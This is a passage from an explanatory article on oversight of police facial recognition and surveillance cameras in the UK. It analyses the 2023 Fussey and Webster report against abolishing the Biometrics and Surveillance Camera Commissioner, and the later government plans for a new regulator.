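Some critics thought police should stop using the technology until they could comply with the rules. According to the University of Essex, civil society groups were already calling for a moratorium, and Fussey's research strengthened their case. In interviews for the London study, Hannah Couchman of Liberty argued that police could not piece together a legal basis from overlapping older laws, and Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, compared the technology to a large-scale identity check. Fussey and Murray drew no conclusion in the study about whether police should use facial recognition in general, but Thompson reported that they urged the Met to stop testing it.

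Porter believed that police should have the tools they need to keep people safe, including facial recognition "in appropriate circumstances". He agreed with the critics, however, that the legal framework was unclear. He recommended that the government review the law on intrusive overt surveillance and update the Code.

The dispute was therefore largely about whether police should wait for proper safeguards, as supporters of a moratorium wanted, or be allowed to continue under Porter's guidance in the meantime. Police would have made fewer arrests under a moratorium, though judging by the London trials, the difference would have been small. Porter's approach relied on forces following advice he could not enforce. The Met used the technology again in 2020, under a legal mandate that, according to the university, addressed many of the points in Fussey and Murray's study.

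## The 2023 report against abolishing the Commissioner

In September 2021, ten months after Porter issued his guidance, the government consulted on moving all the Commissioner's functions to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, introduced in March 2023, kept the abolition but dropped most of the move. It would have ended:

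- the government's duty to publish the Code
- the camera role, because all its functions concern the Code
- the annual reports to Parliament on cameras and biometrics
- the biometrics role, including its general review of how police keep and use DNA and fingerprints.

Only two kinds of biometric casework would have passed to someone else. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner would have decided police requests to keep the DNA and fingerprints of some people without convictions, and reviewed decisions to keep them on national security grounds. Nobody would have taken over the work on cameras, although the ICO would still have regulated the footage as personal data.

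### A commission from the threatened office

In January 2023 the office of Fraser Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked Fussey and Webster to examine what these changes would mean. Tech Monitor reported that the office did so after discussions with the Home Office. This commission was separate from the human rights strand. In May, Sampson gave the interim findings to the MPs examining the bill. The final report is dated October.

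Fussey and Webster (2023), in *Changes to the functions of the BSCC*, analysed the bill and earlier reviews, and interviewed or consulted police officers with national roles, camera managers, industry bodies, regulators and academics. They gave priority to people who run or oversee cameras, who can explain what they use and what they would miss. For example, Tim Raynor of the British Security Industry Association said the Commissioner's guide for camera buyers was due for an update on facial recognition and AI, which nobody else would now write. But these interviews cannot show whether the Code reduced the misuse of cameras. That would require evidence from people under surveillance, or a comparison of systems that do and do not follow the Code.

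The camera users and managers all praised the Commissioner, but some of their reasons call for caution. A chief constable found discussions easier with the Commissioner than with the ICO because the ICO is a regulator. A council official was "not keen on a more rigid regulatory model". Police may well disclose problems earlier to someone who cannot punish them, but praise from the people an office oversees is weak evidence that it restrains them.

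Fussey and Webster also had a stake in the outcome. Both had led strands of the Strategy that the bill would have made redundant, and they quoted Sampson at length on the abolition of his own job. They disclosed their roles and stated that their analysis was independent. They were unpaid as strand leaders, so their stake was more in their work than in their income. It matters more for their assessment of the office's achievements than for their description of the bill, because anyone can check the bill's text.

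For example, Fussey and Webster called the government's later ban on Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites a direct consequence of Sampson's intervention. Sampson had campaigned against the cameras since 2021, calling them "digital asbestos", and had surveyed police forces about their use. He probably helped to put the issue on the agenda, but the minister who announced new controls in November 2022 relied on a security review.

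### The government's three reasons

Ministers wanted simpler rules because they thought the number of oversight bodies confused the police. Fussey and Webster agreed that oversight was fragmented, but objected that the bill would split oversight of cameras from oversight of biometrics when facial recognition was bringing the two together. The government had put both under one person only two years before. The bill would also have complicated oversight in Scotland. Sampson pointed out that if police cameras were purely a data protection issue, they would be a matter for Westminster, when Scotland's own Biometrics Commissioner was about to take them on. A senior officer with a national role on CCTV called simplification "a strange objective" and said nobody in his field would have thought to ask for it.

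The government's second reason was that the Commissioner's role duplicated the work of the ICO, which already regulated personal data from cameras and had published guidance on video surveillance. Fussey and Webster replied that this guidance covers what happens to the data, while the Code also covers whether to install cameras, what to buy, which technical standards to meet and how to train staff. The ICO had described the original plan as an "expansion of our regulatory remit" and wanted extra money for it. One senior officer said that the ICO had stayed away from police meetings on cameras for two years, partly because much of the discussion was not about data protection. This is some of the best evidence in the report, because it suggests that the ICO did not see the work as its own.

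Their other replies to the duplication argument are weaker. They argued that Parliament would not have created a camera commissioner in 2012 if data protection law, then 28 years old, had been enough. But Parliament can create overlapping bodies. They also called the Code "legally binding" in one passage but explained elsewhere that it is not enforceable.

The ICO can investigate and fine, and its remit includes private companies. Fussey and Webster conceded these advantages, but noted that the ICO preferred not to fine public bodies and that, according to a 2021 analysis, Britain had issued no fines over video surveillance under the EU's data protection regulation. The comparison would be fairer if they had applied the same test to the Commissioner, who could not fine anyone.

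The third reason was that laws about particular technologies become outdated quickly, so it is better to legislate for general principles. Fussey and Webster accepted the premise, but found that the bill did not state the principles and contained little on how anyone would enforce them. The government had elsewhere referred to data protection, equality and human rights law, and to the "Peelian principles" of policing, which date from around 1829. The bill was also quite specific about older technologies, providing for DNA and fingerprints, but did not mention facial recognition.

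General principles need detailed policies to put them into practice, and Fussey and Webster thought the Code was well suited to this because the government can revise it without a new act. For example, the revised Code, in force since January 2022, tells chief officers to set up an authorisation process for facial recognition and to publish the categories of people who may go on a watchlist and the criteria for deciding when and where to deploy. In March 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on the same subjects. Both documents deal with the two gaps that the Court of Appeal had found in *Bridges*, but the bill would have abolished the Code.

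### Surveillance and data protection

The report's central claim is that surveillance "is not reducible to data protection". Porter had drawn a similar distinction, and Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, explained it to Fussey and Webster in legal terms. Data protection law mainly requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using data and to keep to its original purpose, while human rights law requires the state to justify watching people at all.

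Some harms are also hard to detect from individual cases. Suppose police scan 20,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, and nobody scanned is on the watchlist. If the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000 from the first group and one in 2,000 from the second, it will produce two false alerts for the first group and ten for the second. Each of the 12 people could complain about their own case, but the five-to-one ratio becomes visible only when someone collects and compares everyone's results.

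Group profiling may leave no individual with a personal complaint. For example, software could estimate the age and sex of passers-by without identifying them, and police could send more patrols wherever it counted many young men. Because the software identifies nobody, the information may fall outside data protection law, yet the young men would still come under more suspicion. John Whittingdale, the minister responsible for the bill, argued that drawing inferences about people from biometric data is less invasive than identifying them. Fussey and Webster answered that a less invasive practice can still need oversight.

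They also considered people who change their behaviour because of cameras. In a survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 agreed that they would stay away from events where they knew police would use live facial recognition.

Existing law already covers some of these harms, as Bridges showed by winning on the equality duty and the data protection impact assessment. The government could therefore reasonably object that equality law and the courts cover what data protection does not. But someone has to bring a case, and Bridges waited more than two and a half years for his ruling. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which the government named as another overseer, had called for police to suspend facial recognition, but they kept using it.

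The argument shows that a body with a wider remit than data protection should check how police use cameras. It does not show that the Commissioner was doing this well, since the Commissioner could not demand a force's error rates either. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO maintained that data protection law "must remain central" to the governance of biometrics. This is compatible with Fussey and Webster's position, because they wanted additional oversight and did not propose to weaken data protection.

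The bill, however, might have weakened data protection law by narrowing the definition of personal data to information about people whom an organisation could identify by "reasonable means" at the time. Fussey and Webster cited the data protection specialist Chris Pounder, who warned that the face of a passer-by who was not on a watchlist might no longer count as personal data if the system deleted it at once. The High Court had held in *Bridges* that such a face was personal data. The government would have relied more heavily on data protection law while reducing what it covered.

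### What they wanted to save

Fussey and Webster argued that the Code supported much of the office's other work, including the Strategy, the certification scheme, the buyers' guide, the technical standards group and the training modules. No statute requires any of these. Trade bodies could in theory have continued some of them, but the bill gave nobody the responsibility or funding to do so.

The report's best example of the office's informal work concerns number plate cameras, which spread without any specific law. The national system had an estimated error rate of up to 2%, which could mean 1.2 million misreadings a day, based on Sampson's 2021 figure of 60 million daily reads. Fussey and Webster described these as misidentified motorists, which overstates the problem, because many misread plates will match no car of interest to the police. Porter had set up an independent advisory group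 that brought critics and police together. One founding member recalled that police had not thought through how long they kept the data or who could see it, and that they tightened their procedures as a result. Sampson still wanted specific legislation on the cameras, but the police lead on the subject did not think it was pressing.

The report's recommendations were to:

- keep the Code, with a designated body to encourage compliance
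- keep annual reporting to Parliament
- explore keeping the Commissioner's role and strengthening it
- if the role had to go, explore moving some of its functions to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office.

Porter had already argued for the last of these. Fussey and Webster cited a 2019 tribunal case to show how normally overt cameras can serve covert purposes. A police officer had discreetly used a body-worn camera while interviewing a homeowner, and the tribunal found that this could amount to covert surveillance requiring authorisation.

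### The bill falls and the office survives

Sampson had already resigned in August 2023, with effect from the end of October. IFSEC Global's *Biometrics & Surveillance Camera Commissioner resigns* (2023) attributed his decision to the expected abolition. After reading the report, he was "more concerned than ever" about a gap in oversight, according to the official press release *Report finds worrying vacuum in surveillance camera plans*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner also welcomed the report. The government kept its plan to abolish the role, and Sampson's successor, Eastaugh, spent part of his term preparing to hand over the biometric casework.

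The bill fell with the 2024 election, so the report cannot be credited with saving the office. The new Labour government revived much of the bill in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but left out the abolition of the Commissioner and the Code. An interim Biometrics Commissioner, Francesca Whitelaw, started in July 2025, but the camera role stayed vacant until Webster took over both roles on 1 November 2025. According to *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*, he was selected through an open competition. He had argued for keeping the office two years earlier, but there is no evidence that he had the job in mind at the time.

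### A new law and regulator

The government had long resisted a new law on facial recognition. In 2022 it rejected a House of Lords committee's call for a national body to oversee new police technologies. According to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects Lords police inquiry's biometrics tech recommendations*, the government planned to rely on existing bodies such as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, which it had proposed abolishing the year before. But in July 2025, Computer Weekly reported, Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, confirmed that the government was drawing up a new framework.

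On 4 December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation proposing a single body to take over the roles of the Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic evidence. The dispute over a moratorium returned, with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch arguing in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* that a government serious about consulting would stop police using facial recognition until it had the results. Police use grew instead, with a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, leading to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The government also spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans.

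The government published its plans on 4 November 2026, about six months late. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute for police and other public bodies, and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, and their systems would need independent testing for bias. Police and private businesses would each have their own statutory code.

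Like the 2023 bill, these plans would end the Commissioner's separate office, but they would give its functions to a stronger successor. The fate of those functions had been Fussey and Webster's main concern, so Webster could support the plans without contradicting the report. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the compliance powers and the extension to commercial users. He also asked which safeguards would be in the act and which only in a code, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. Fussey has made no known public response to the plans.

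The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced when Webster made his statement on 17 November. The table compares the main proposals from Porter's 2020 guidance and the 2023 report with the position in late 2026.

| Proposal | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Code | 2020 | Adopted in January 2022 |
| Publish limits on watchlists and locations | 2020 | Included in the 2022 Code, to which police must have regard; binding rules promised |
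| Review the law on intrusive overt surveillance | 2020 | Partly adopted, through the planned law on biometrics and similar technologies |
| Keep the Code and a body to promote it | 2023 | Both still exist; the government plans a new statutory code and regulator |
| Keep annual reporting to Parliament | 2023 | The legal duty remains |
| Strengthen the Commissioner's role | 2023 | No new powers so far; promised for the successor body |
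| Otherwise, move functions to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office | 2023 | Not adopted |
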